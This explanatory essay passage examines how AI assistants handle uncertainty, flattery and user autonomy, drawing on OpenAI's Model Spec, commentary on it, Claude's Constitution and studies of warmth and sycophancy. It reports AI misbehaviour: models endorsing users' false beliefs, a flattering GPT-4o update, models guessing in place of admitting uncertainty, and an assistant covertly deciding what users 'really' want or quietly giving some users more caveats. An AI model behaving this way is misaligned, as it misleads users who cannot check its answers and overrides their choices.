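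OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganising it around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

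OpenAI wants its models to respect a user's choice even when they disagree with it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as possible regret over an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. In March 2026, OpenAI had said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously. Applied to how users check answers, this supports telling an accepter that an answer is doubtful, but not withholding the answer for their own good.

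The new version also covers what a model may infer from earlier conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use this context silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. This leaves room for adapting to a user's habits. But if an assistant gives someone more caveats or slower answers than other people get, it should be open about it, because otherwise they can't object when it has misjudged them.

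Some of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change. In the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, while "Don't be sycophantic" was a stronger, user-level rule. Mowshowitz says that under the current version users can still override user-level rules explicitly, and that context alone can override guidelines. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, the model could leave out its uncertainty because a user seems to want a quick reply, even if the user didn't ask it to. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A more useful example would be a request for a one-word answer about a medicine when the model is unsure.

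OpenAI's models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how well the models express uncertainty. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its models didn't yet fully reflect the October version. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate on AA-Omniscience, published less than three weeks later, suggests that guessing is one of the ways they still fall short.

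*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

Anthropic compares relying on Claude to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is reasonable even for people who can't verify the information themselves. But the source has to be reliable, and people's trust has to depend on how reliable it is. Accepters will struggle to meet the second condition because they seldom discover errors that would lower their trust. Unless someone else points out the errors, they rely on the assistant to say when it is unsure.

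### Does flattery cost accepters most?

Flattery plausibly harms accepters more than verifiers, but there is little direct evidence. Warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse. A warm assistant may give the same facts in a friendlier tone, while a sycophantic one changes its answer to please the user, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

If a sycophantic assistant confirms ten false beliefs for an accepter and ten for a verifier who catches 70% of errors, the accepter keeps all ten and the verifier keeps three. This assumes that both hear the same number of false confirmations and that verifiers still check answers that agree with them. Verifiers may not check those answers, since people tend to check the ones that contradict what they already think. They could then lose much of their advantage over accepters on these errors.

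The evidence on tone is weaker still. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot increased agreement without clearly reducing accuracy. To show that warmth harms accepters most, researchers would have to compare its effects on people who check answers and people who don't.

Warmth may also make the answers worse. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. If making an assistant friendlier has this effect, accepters will receive more errors even if the tone doesn't sway them.

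Relying on user ratings can make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. People who don't check an answer can't mark it down for being wrong, so ratings penalise pleasing but false answers less when more of the raters are accepters. Developers can counter this by having experts grade a sample of highly rated answers for accuracy. They can also train models not to endorse any user's false beliefs, which doesn't require knowing who checks.
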